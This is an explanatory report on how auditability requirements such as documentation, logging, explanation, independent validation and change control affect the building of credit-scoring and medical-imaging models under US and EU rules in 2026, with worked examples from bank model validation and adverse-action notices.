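# How auditability requirements change the way machine learning systems are built

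## What auditability requirements ask of a machine learning system

In machine learning, a developer fits a mathematical model to examples instead of writing a program's rules by hand. Banks use such models to decide who may borrow, and hospitals use them to read scans. The finished model is a large set of fitted numbers, so an outsider usually cannot tell from the program alone what data went into it, how well it works or why it gave a particular answer. Several bodies of law and supervision therefore impose auditability requirements, which oblige developers and users to leave enough evidence for an outsider to check how a system was built and how it behaves. These requirements may change what engineers build or only add paperwork at the end of a project.

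Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that a household applying for a loan will default within a year, based on a few dozen facts such as income, debts and missed payments. An examiner from the bank's supervisor would probably start with the model's purpose and the loans it covers, then turn to the training data. The data contain no repayment outcomes for applicants the bank refused, so the examiner would want to know how the developers dealt with that gap. The examiner would next review the test results, including a test on loans from after the training period, and a report by people who did not build the model. For one refused applicant, the examiner might ask which version of the model ran that day, what inputs it received and which of them raised the estimated risk. If the bank refitted the model last spring, it should be able to show who approved the change and which tests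 the team repeated.

A government agency or an officially authorized private body examines software that marks suspected bleeding on CT scans of the head so that a radiologist reads those scans first. The examiner asks the company selling it which hospitals and scanners supplied the images, who labelled them, and how often the labellers disagreed. The examiner also asks how many bleeds the model missed, and whether it missed more in some groups of patients. A pattern of pixels can't be stated as a reason the way a lender can cite a missed payment, so the examiner may have to accept a highlighted region on the scan and good test results. Updates matter more here than at the bank because one release can change how scans are read in every hospital that has bought the product.

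### The five demands

Auditability requirements cover documentation, logging, explanation, independent validation and control of changes. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains some version of all five for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in credit scoring, recruitment and many medical devices.

Documentation is a written account of a system's purpose, design, data, testing and risks. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a law firm's marked-up text of the Act as it now stands. The Act requires the provider to draw up this documentation before the system goes on sale and then keep it current. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The contents range from the reasons for design choices to signed and dated test reports. A team that writes the file afterwards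 has to reconstruct decisions that nobody recorded.

Logging produces a different sort of evidence because the system creates the record during use. Under the Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the Act sets minimum contents for the log, including the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match. For a credit-scoring model, it gives only the log's purposes, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system after sale, so the provider must work out which events to record for those purposes.

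An explanation can cover the model as a whole or a single output. An interpretable model is one whose structure shows how each input affects the result. For other models, a developer can use a separate method after training to explain the output, but this post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. The AI Act requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but it does not specify which approach to take.

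Independent validation is a critical review by qualified people who did not build the model. US bank supervisors call the underlying idea "effective challenge". Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it requires reviewers with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. If developers can ignore the reviewers, the review produces a report but doesn't change the model.

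The AI Act subjects some systems to much closer outside review than others. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, the provider of a credit-scoring system checks its own compliance before the system goes into use, without an outside body. For a medical device that already needs outside review, the reviewing organisation, which EU law calls a notified body, can obtain full access to the training and test data where its task requires it, order further tests, and run its own if the maker's tests do not satisfy it. When every other reasonable means of checking has failed, it can ask for the trained model, including its parameters. If the training data fall short of the legal standard, the maker has to retrain the model before applying again.

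Change control requires every change to a system in use to be recorded and tested, and larger changes to be approved again. The simplest way to comply is to ship a locked model, whose parameters stay fixed in use so that the same input always gives the same output. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the legal requirements. Providers may make certain changes without a new assessment if they describe them in advance.

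These requirements depend on one another. A validator can repeat a developer's result only if the documentation identifies the exact data and code used to produce it. A log entry about a refused loan is of little use unless it identifies the model version. Every change to the system makes part of the documentation out of date, so the cost of compliance depends heavily on how often new versions are released.

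### Model classes and a measure of accuracy

The difficulty of meeting these demands also depends on the model class, a family of models with the same mathematical form. The traditional choice in lending is logistic regression. If p is the probability of default and x₁ to xₙ are facts about the applicant, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of default, and training finds the coefficients b that best fit past loans. Each coefficient shows directly how its input affects the odds. If a missed payment in the past year has a coefficient of 0.7, it multiplies the odds of default by e^0.7, or about two, whatever the other inputs are.

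A scorecard turns such a model into a table of points. The developer divides each input into bands and gives each band a whole number of points. The lender adds up an applicant's points, which a loan officer can check by hand, and accepts applicants who score above a cut-off. On a common scale, 20 points correspond to a doubling of the odds, so the missed payment above would lower an applicant's score by about 20 points.

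A boosted tree model combines many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions (is income below €30,000? has the applicant missed a payment?) that ends in a number. The boosting program fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones and adds up their outputs. With several hundred trees, the model can capture combinations, such as a debt that matters only when income is irregular, which logistic regression misses unless the developer includes them. However, no single coefficient describes the effect of a missed payment, because that effect depends on the applicant's other characteristics.

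A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the examples. Networks are the usual choice for images, where no individual pixel means much and the useful features are shapes and textures that nobody has to define beforehand. An imaging network can have millions of weights, and an examiner with all of them would still struggle to say what any one does.

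To compare classes, developers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of defaulters a model flags against the share of repayers it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. The area under it is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. Two defaulters and three repayers make six pairs, so a model that orders five of them correctly has an AUC of about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Banks often quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is twice the AUC minus one.

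AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. Halving every predicted probability of default leaves the AUC unchanged, but a bank that set its reserves by the halved figures would hold too little. An examiner therefore also needs to see whether predicted default rates match actual ones, and a higher AUC does not by itself show that a model is better for the job.

### Three bodies of rules and their force in late 2026

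Bank supervisors group these duties under model risk management, a bank's procedures for listing, checking, approving and monitoring the models it relies on. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The agencies say that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model management. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative or agentic AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), and also withdrew its examination guidance on credit-scoring models, in place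 since 1997.

European law requires a bank to get its supervisor's permission before it uses an internal ratings-based (IRB) model to calculate its credit-risk capital, the cushion it must hold against bad loans. For the largest banks in the euro area, that supervisor is the European Central Bank (ECB). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439* (2022) directs supervisors to examine, among other things, the quality of a bank's documentation and the independence of its validators. In the recitals, the European Commission (2022) adds that the assessment covers every requirement, however minor, and compliance "at all times" rather than only on first application.

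The ECB's guide to internal models (ECB, 2025) explains how the ECB interprets the law when it decides whether to let banks use such models, so banks have a strong reason to follow the guide even though it is not law. The ECB added a section on machine learning in July 2025. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), the section is meant to ensure that machine learning models are adequately explainable, and the ECB also expects their performance to justify their complexity. The consultancy Management Solutions reports in *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* that the guide's latest update, which it dates to June 2026, kept these expectations. They cover models that feed the capital calculation, so they may not apply to a scoring model that a bank uses only to accept or refuse applicants.

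Medical device law is binding in both the United States and Europe, and for most diagnostic software it applies before the first sale. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the American routes to market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reserves its fullest review, premarket approval, for high-risk devices. Most AI products are radiology tools that enter through the lighter 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. By October 2024 the FDA had authorised 1,016 AI devices. Authorisation does not guarantee that a device has been clinically validated, and the paper cites a finding that about 43% of such devices lack clinical validation data. It also reports that makers publicly disclose the demographic diversity of their training data for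 fewer than 30% of AI devices, though reviewers may have seen more.

In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher and needs a notified body's review. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) explain in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the AI Act also covers such devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from the Act's direct requirements. Parliament and Council chose a narrower change in July 2026, which lets the Commission lift particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties. Freyer and colleagues expect the wider reform of device law in 2027 or 2028 at the earliest.

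The AI Act itself has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages, and those for high-risk systems have not begun. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, fixed new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the Act's own list, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
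| Systems in products under other EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators delayed the duties because the technical standards on how to comply were late, many national authorities were not ready, and going ahead would have raised costs. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. Other parts of the Act were not delayed. According to the law firm Cooley, the duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into products, have applied since August 2025.

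In December 2026, the same credit-scoring model could face non-binding guidance in New York and, if it feeds the capital calculation, a binding permission regime in Frankfurt. In Frankfurt it could also face AI Act duties that take effect a year later. These differences matter when tracing engineering changes to the rules. A European lender that changes its engineering this year may be preparing for the AI Act duties, but it is not yet bound by them.

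### Three hypotheses, and why they are hard to test

A common claim is that auditability requirements favour automation, because keeping records by hand takes time at every release. An automated pipeline is software that runs data preparation, training, testing and release as repeatable, recorded steps, so it produces much of the evidence as it runs. If the claim is right, teams with a duty to document their work should adopt pipelines sooner than similar teams without that duty. But teams that release often want pipelines anyway, because manual steps cause mistakes, so early adoption may not be a result of the duty.

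Some also claim that the rules favour larger firms. Much of the work costs about the same whether a system serves a thousand customers or ten million, so a small firm pays more per customer. EU legislators have responded by letting small and medium-sized firms, and since July 2026 somewhat larger "small mid-caps", supply the technical documentation in simplified form. The US bank guidance places more of the burden on large firms, since it is aimed at the biggest banks. Large firms also have more data and engineers, which would give them an advantage in machine learning regardless of the rules.

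The claim about simpler models has the clearest support in the supervisors' own words. The Federal Reserve writes that a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity and that testing should be more rigorous for complex models. Under the ECB's test of justified complexity, a bank that wants boosted trees must argue for them. Both make a complex model harder to defend. But the US agencies also accept interpretability measures, or a comparison with other models, where a review of the underlying theory is impractical. Banks could therefore respond by buying explanation tools and keeping the complex model they wanted.

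These claims could be tested by comparing similar firms with and without a rule, before and after it took effect. Such comparisons are rare because a rule usually applies to every bank or device maker in a jurisdiction from the same day, which leaves no comparison group. The $30 billion threshold in the US guidance is of limited help because it indicates where the guidance is expected to be relevant rather than setting a sharp cutoff, and the text is less than eight months old. A comparison inside one firm may be more useful. The AI Act counts credit scoring as high-risk but exempts the detection of financial fraud, so the same engineers at a bank may work on both kinds of system. The tasks still differ, however, because fraudsters adapt to a model within weeks and borrowers mostly do not.

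Even a clear change in practice can have several causes. A lender may use a scorecard because its supervisor made anything else too troublesome, but it may also have too little data for boosted trees to do better, find the scorecard cheaper to run, or have managers who distrust models they cannot follow because they once lost money on one. Freyer and colleagues write that the paperwork and cost of reassessment often lead device makers to sell a model that stays fixed after launch. That is plausible, and they know the field, but it is a judgement in a comment article with one author at the device maker Philips, not a measurement. A maker worried about lawsuits might also lock its model even if no regulator were involved. Surveys of companies have a further weakness, because the people who answer them would gain from lighter rules. Evidence that a rule caused a change is more persuasive when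 the change starts with the rule, is absent where the rule does not apply, and cannot be explained equally well by data, cost or caution.

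## How independent validation changes model development in banks

In a bank with strong independent validation, a separate team can stop a model that developers have spent months building. Developers know this when they start, so the prospect of review can influence how they build the model. Large US banks built their procedures around the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, which described each step in far more detail than SR 26-2 does.

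### One model's route through a large bank

Suppose a large bank wants a new model for personal loans. The developer first writes down the model's purpose, such as estimating the chance that applicants for unsecured loans of up to $40,000 will default within twelve months. Reviewers later judge the data, tests and results against that purpose. If the mortgage department also wants to use the model, someone has to show that it works for mortgages, and the bank's risk-control staff can forbid the new use until then.

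The model also needs an entry in the bank's inventory, which covers models in use, under development and recently retired. Under the 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and other agencies, the entry lists the model's purpose, inputs, outputs and restrictions, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validations. A variant that needs its own validation gets its own entry. A developer who wants separate versions for three regions may therefore need three reviews, which is probably a reason to build one model with region as an input. Internal auditors check that the inventory is complete, because a model left off it would not be reviewed.

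Many banks then assign a risk tier. In 2011 the agencies wanted the depth of review to match a model's complexity and importance, though they did not prescribe tiers. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) describes a tiered approach for predictive models, in which a high-risk model gets every test in depth and a low-risk one may need little more than a basic comparison with outcomes and periodic monitoring. The personal loan model would probably go in the top tier, since it is used to decide who gets credit. The developer supplies the facts behind the rating, such as the expected volume of lending, and has an interest in a low rating, so the tier means more if the reviewers can overrule it.

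The development file takes the most work. Someone unfamiliar with the model must be able to learn from it how the model operates, what it assumes and where it fails. The developer sets out the mathematics, compares the design with alternatives and shows that the data suit the purpose. If the bank has no records for some group of applicants and uses loans bought from another lender instead, the developer must identify and justify the substitution. The file also holds the test plans and results, including results for extreme inputs and for conditions in which the model performs poorly. Reviewers can reject a choice that the file does not support, so a developer who tries forty sets of inputs in March needs notes from March to justify the chosen set in September. The agencies acknowledged that developers who know a model well may see little value in this documentation, and told banks to give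 them incentives to produce it.

Reviewers next assess conceptual soundness, meaning whether the data and design make sense for the job. Sudjianto, of the software company H2O.ai, and Zhang, of Wells Fargo, draw on their experience in bank model risk management. The data checks they describe cover missing incomes, inconsistent formats, impossible credit scores, and outliers, which may be typing errors or accurate figures for rich applicants. They prefer inputs with a plain meaning, such as the ratio of debt to income, and relationships that run in one direction. Reviewers also test how the model responds to small changes in its inputs. If a 1% rise in reported income moved an applicant's estimated risk from 4% to 9%, they would call the model unstable, and the bank might have to redesign it or limit its use.

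A developer who expects these questions has a reason to leave out an input that adds a little accuracy but is hard to explain. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend the same restraint for interactions between inputs. They describe good practice but give no figures on how often a review changes a design.

Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what borrowers did. If 10,000 loans each carry a predicted 3% chance of default, the bank should expect 300 defaults. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, and the count would fall between roughly 267 and 333 about 95% of the time. A count of 390 would call for an investigation. In practice, a recession affects many borrowers at once, so the true range is wider, and developers and reviewers can disagree about how much wider.

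Loans held back at random from the training data are a weak test here, because those borrowers lived through the same economy as the borrowers in the training data. The agencies expected back-testing, which uses data from a period not used in development. They also wanted early-warning measures where outcomes take a long time to observe. For the personal loan model, one such measure might be the share of new borrowers who miss any of their first three payments.

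Reviewers have the most power at approval. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints until the developers fix them. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. Reviewers might approve the personal loan model on condition that the bank caps loans to applicants with less than two years of credit history.

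These powers support effective challenge, for which the US agencies in 2011 wanted reviewers to have the right incentives, skill and standing. The Prudential Regulation Authority, or PRA (2024), which supervises British banks, likewise links the effectiveness of control staff to their stature and to powers such as restricting a model's use. The US agencies suggested that a record of cases in which validation changed a model or its use would be evidence of influence. Banks rarely publish such records, so an outsider can't easily tell a strong validation team from one that approves nearly every model.

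Once the model is running, the bank logs every change to its code and controls who can make changes. Staff track how often loan officers overrule the model. If the officers overrule it often, or regularly do better than it does, the model probably needs rebuilding. The developer has to supply the monitoring reports, and reviewers can require a recalibration or a new model when results stay outside the bank's limits.

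Under SR 11-7, the bank also reviewed at least once a year whether the model still worked and whether the earlier validation was still enough. This review did not have to be a full revalidation, though some banks may have read it that way. In 2025, the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

A material change needs validation before release. The bank tests the old and new versions against the same outcomes, and if the new one does no better, the developers are expected to do more work before it replaces the old one. A team that could easily retrain its model every month may therefore save its changes for one release a year.

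### What SR 26-2 relaxed

The replacement guidance keeps effective challenge and the main components of validation but gives banks much more discretion over how to carry them out.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks mainly concerned | All sizes, though the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which adopted it in 2017, generally left out banks with under $1 billion in assets | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
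| Depth of review | In proportion to complexity and importance, with a review of each model at least once a year | Depends largely on materiality, with no fixed interval |
| Use before validation | Possible as a temporary exception, or where data are lacking, with other controls in place | Also possible for an urgent business need, with suitable controls |
| Review of theory | Theory documented and generally supported by published research | Interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical for some models |
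| Independence | Separation from developers, supported by pay and reporting lines | Quality of review matters more than organisational structure |
| Departing from the guidance | Banks "should confirm that their practices conform" | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

In the new text, materiality depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output, which the bank can measure by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is what the model is for, and models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk count as riskier. A model used to choose which customers get a marketing letter might score low on both. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may do no more than identify such a model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

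Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Under SR 11-7, control staff could already grant temporary exceptions, and banks were expected to judge independence "by actions and outcomes". The change to the review of theory may matter more for machine learning. No published economic theory explains why several hundred boosted trees should predict default, so a reviewer applying the old text strictly could easily object to such a model. Under the new text, the developer can respond by comparing the trees with the bank's existing scorecard, so complex models should get through review somewhat more easily.

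*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a note the law firm Orrick published a week after the overhaul, identifies practices banks might now revise, including validation on a fixed cycle, rules that place validators in a separate part of the organisation, and set lists of tasks for internal auditors. It also suggests lighter oversight for immaterial models and a review of the model inventory, since a narrower definition of "model" may exclude some tools.

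That is advice about what banks could do, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no public evidence that any bank has dropped these practices. Useful evidence would include the number of validations completed before and after April, the size of validation teams, or the share of models that go into use before their review is finished.

Banks also have reasons to move slowly. The federal agencies can still act against unsafe practices, and they plan to ask for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI, which might lead to new expectations. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state supervisors, whose members oversee about 79% of US banks, has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect AI. A bank that disbanded its validation team in May could have struggled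 to answer examiners' questions in October.

### How long supervisors take to approve a model

A model that sets a bank's capital must first pass internal validation and then be approved by the supervisor. For *Exploring internal ratings based models* (2026), the UK arm of the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton surveyed nine banks and building societies, six of which used IRB models and two of which were applying to use them.

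The headline result is that 78% of banks with approved models took more than 18 months to get from model development to approval. This includes development time, so it does not show how long the supervisor spent on the application. It is also unclear which firms the percentage covers. Seven out of nine firms is 78%, but no whole number out of six gives that percentage, so the figure seems to include firms that do not yet use IRB models. The result supports little beyond the view that approval is slow.

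Firms whose models were not approved also reported long waits. A third waited more than a year for feedback, another third waited more than two years, and a third were still unsure what they had to do next. One respondent had developed an AI or machine learning model, but none had permission to use one. Four of the nine said that their IRB models, though important to strategy, mainly served regulatory compliance. If so, much of this work is done to satisfy the supervisor and has little influence on lending.

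The answers on staffing are hard to interpret. Validation teams ranged from 1 to 50 full-time staff and development teams from 3 to 75, with no visible link to the size of the bank. Grant Thornton warns that people who work on several stages may have been counted twice or not at all. The survey also doesn't report monetary costs.

When Germany introduced IRB models, applications queued because supervisors had too few people to examine every model at once. From 2007, they generally took applications in order of arrival. A bank also had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years before approval. A developer with a better model in 2007 could not have used it to set capital until about 2010, which gave the bank a strong reason to apply with the model it already used.

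### Whether approval produced better models

In the German queue, banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, which created something close to an experiment. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied what happened to the risk estimates in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 chose the IRB approach. Each had some loans in approved portfolios, where the bank's own estimate of default risk determined its required capital, and others still under the standard approach, where the estimate did not. The banks reported estimates for both.

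The data come from the German central bank's credit register and cover corporate loans of at least €1.5 million between 2008 and 2012. The averages for the 45 banks were as follows.

| | Approved portfolios | Portfolios not yet approved |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

In the approved portfolios, predictions were too low in every year of the study. In the others, they were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The two groups contained different borrowers, so averages alone can't show that approval caused the difference.

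To deal with this, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two or more of these banks at once. A default on one loan normally counts as a default on all of a company's loans, so every bank is estimating the same probability, whatever the terms of its own contract. In simplified form, their regression is

log(PD) = firm-year effect + bank-year effect + δA + controls + error

PD is the estimated probability of default, and A is 1 if the loan belongs to an approved portfolio and 0 otherwise. The firm-year effect controls for everything about a company in a given year, including a bad year for its industry. The bank-year effect does the same for each bank, including any general caution or optimism in its estimates. The coefficient δ therefore measures how estimates for the same company in the same year differ between approved and unapproved portfolios. Estimates were 22% to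 29% lower in approved portfolios.

The approved models did, however, rank borrowers slightly better. Banks had started with the models for which they had the most data and experience, and supervisors had held back weaker ones. Supervisory review therefore seems to have been reasonably good at selecting models that ranked borrowers well. It may not have improved any individual model, and it did not prevent the estimates from being too low.

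Behn and colleagues calculate that putting actual default rates into the capital formula would have raised the requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. They think the most natural explanation is that banks used their discretion to reduce their capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, where a small reduction saves the most capital, the average predicted default rate was 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%. Part of that gap would appear even if banks estimated risk honestly, because sorting loans by predicted risk puts accidental underestimates in the lowest group. More persuasive evidence is that, among approved portfolios, banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same company in the same year.

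Banks do not seem to have cut their default estimates for existing customers when a portfolio was approved, and a supervisor might have noticed such a cut. But in approved portfolios, defaults exceeded predictions by more on loans made in the year after the 2007 reform than on loans made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loan officers may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions of borrowers, such as doubts about the management, which some models use as inputs. A reviewer who examined only the model's design and code would miss this.

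The study can't rule out a more innocent explanation. If several banks compete for a customer, the bank whose model estimates the lowest risk is the most likely to make the loan, so its new loans will tend to carry estimates that are too low. But banks charged higher interest on loans in approved portfolios, even to the same company in the same year, which suggests that they knew the risk was higher than they had reported. The register doesn't record interest rates, however, so the researchers had to infer them for a much smaller set of loans.

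Large banks gained from the arrangement. The 45 IRB banks, which had average assets of €133 billion compared with €1.3 billion for the rest, increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. Within the IRB banks, loans in approved portfolios grew about 8% more than loans outside them. Because this second comparison holds the type of bank constant, it suggests that the lower capital requirement caused the increase.

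Supervisors have tightened the system since 2012. The international standards now set a higher minimum for estimated default probabilities. They also include an output floor, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the basis for its capital requirement, cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. In 2017 the ECB began a review of approved models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations. A repeat of the study on today's loans might well find a smaller gap.

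The German results are also weak evidence about independent validation. By the time a portfolio was approved, a supervisor had reviewed the model, and on approval its estimates began to determine capital. δ measures the combined effect of both. If review raised the estimates by 5% and the incentive to save capital lowered them by 30%, they would fall by about 26% overall, well within the range that Behn and colleagues found. The comparison group does not help to separate the two effects, because its models belonged to the same banks and had probably been through internal checks too. A better test would use models that face independent review but have no effect on capital, such as those a US bank uses only to accept or refuse applicants, and compare their predictions before and after the reviewers' changes. Banks' validation files contain the records needed for this comparison.

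## Explainability rules and the models lenders choose

A US lender that refuses a loan has to give the applicant its reasons, usually within 30 days. In the EU, a bank that wants to use its own model to calculate its capital requirements has to show its supervisor that people can understand how the model sorts borrowers. Logistic regression meets both requirements with little extra work, while boosted trees need more. If auditability requirements push companies towards simpler models, the effect should therefore be easiest to see in lending.

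### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the refusal notice must either state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or fell short of the lender's internal standards.

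The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds details that affect model choice. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must name it even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. However, the lender only has to name the factors. "Length of residence" is enough, without saying that the stay was too short or why that matters. This is a much lighter duty than explaining the model, since the lender doesn't have to disclose any weights or tell the applicant what to change.

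Lenders still have a duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even though the CFPB withdrew some of its guidance on the subject in May 2025. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) covered 67 documents, including a 2022 circular in which the bureau told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from this duty, and a 2023 circular on the bureau's sample notices. The bureau did not object to either circular in particular, and the withdrawal may not be final. But it also announced that it would limit its own enforcement to what statute requires, so a lender with vague notices probably has less to fear from the bureau than it did in 2024. States and other federal agencies have overlapping powers.

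In August 2026, the bureau's published text of Regulation B still required lenders to give reasons for refusals. A 2026 rule changed another part of the regulation. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), it removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that harmed a protected group more than others. Lenders now have one less reason to examine how each input affects a model's decisions.

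### From points lost to reasons

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with four factors and a pass mark of 150, where every 20 points doubles the odds. The lender refuses a loan to an applicant who scores 123. To choose the reasons for the refusal, the lender needs a benchmark for each factor. The CFPB accepts either the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or the average for all applicants. The figures below are invented.

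| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 20 | 38 | −18 | 41 | −21 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 33 | −8 | 36 | −11 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 44 | −4 | 55 | −15 |
| Length of credit history | 38 | 37 | +1 | 40 | −2 |
| Total | 123 | 152 | −29 | 172 | −49 |

Debt lowered the applicant's score the most under both benchmarks, but the second-largest factor was time in the current job under the first and missed payments under the second. A lender that gives two reasons could therefore send either of two notices for the same refusal and still follow an accepted method. The regulation does not set a number of reasons, though according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

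The calculation takes only subtraction, so an examiner with the scorecard and the two sets of averages can check any notice by hand. The gaps also add up to the full 29-point difference between the applicant and the benchmark, which means the applicant's odds of default are about 2.7 times those of a typical borrower who just passed (2^(29/20) ≈ 2.7).

### Why boosted trees make the step harder

Both accepted methods start from a separate score for each factor, which boosted trees don't normally produce. Suppose a tree model subtracts nothing for high debt alone, 10 points for irregular income alone, and 40 points when an applicant has both. Debt accounts for none of the 40 points if it is counted first, but 30 if it is counted after irregular income.

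The number of points attributed to each factor depends on which is counted first. If high debt is first, it removes no points and irregular income removes 40. If irregular income is first, it removes 10 and high debt removes 30. High debt is therefore either irrelevant or the main reason for the loss, depending on the order. Shapley values, a common post-hoc method, average the two orders and assign 15 points to debt and 25 to income. These figures add up to 40, but they depend on a convention for dividing the loss, and a different convention could rank the factors differently.

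A real model might have 30 inputs, many of them related to one another. To measure how much high debt lowers an applicant's score, the software has to assume a more normal level of debt, and it may score a combination of income and debt that hardly any real borrower has. The commentary allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two accepted ones. A lender using boosted trees would find it hard to prove that similarity, because the accepted methods themselves require points for each factor.

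Developers can reduce the problem during training by restricting each tree to one input. The lender can then add up the outputs of all the trees that use debt, do the same for income, and get something very close to a scorecard. However, the model can't learn that debt matters more when income is irregular. Allowing two inputs per tree lets it learn how pairs of inputs interact, and the lender can still inspect each pair on a chart.

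US lenders can still use boosted trees, particularly because the notice only has to name the main factors. But they have to choose an explanation method and defend it, which they barely have to do with a scorecard.

### What European supervisors ask of a complex capital model

An IRB model sorts borrowers into grades, each with its own estimated probability of default. The European Banking Authority drafts common standards for EU banks, and its *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023) lists the capital rules that are hardest to meet with complex models. Article 171 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires a bank to use consistent criteria for assigning borrowers to grades, and to document them well enough for staff to add their own judgement. Under Article 174, the inputs should affect the rating in a way that fits their economic meaning. If a model lowered some borrowers' ratings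 as their income rose, the bank would have to explain why.

The machine learning section of the ECB's guide, added in July 2025, turns these general duties into specific tasks. The consultancy iason's *Argo Collection* (2025) summarises the section, which covers models that have many parameters, capture highly non-linear relationships or need very large amounts of data. This description fits boosted trees and neural networks much better than ordinary logistic regression.

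Suppose a euro-area bank wants to replace the logistic regression in its mortgage model with boosted trees. The ECB generally expects the bank to treat this first move to machine learning as a material change, which needs the supervisor's approval. The bank has to give an economic rationale for the model's structure and inputs, and show that the improvement in performance justifies the added complexity. The summary by iason mentions no minimum improvement. If the AUC on later loans rises from 0.78 to 0.79, the bank can't be sure in advance that the gain is enough.

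Validators then test whether the result holds up when they change the training settings or the random numbers used in training. The bank must record the random seeds and, where relevant, the order of the training data, so that someone else can rebuild the same model. It also has to show how much each input contributes, across all borrowers and for a single borrower. The tools it uses for this need their own review at least once a year. Before overriding a rating, a loan officer must understand the model's main inputs and consult suitable explanation tools.

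A bank could meet all of these expectations, and the guide allows models that update themselves if the bank justifies the approach and prevents material changes from taking effect automatically. But a bank that keeps its logistic regression avoids most of the extra work. The expectations also scale with the role of machine learning, so a bank that uses it only to prepare data or check another model can expect lighter requirements.

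### What banks did with their capital models

Banks were avoiding complex capital models well before the ECB wrote this section. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), an association of financial firms, found that the share of surveyed firms using machine learning in regulatory capital models fell from 20% in 2018 to 10% in 2019. The low share in both years is more informative than the size of the fall. Banks take years to get capital models approved and replaced, so a halving in twelve months may partly reflect who answered or what they counted as machine learning.

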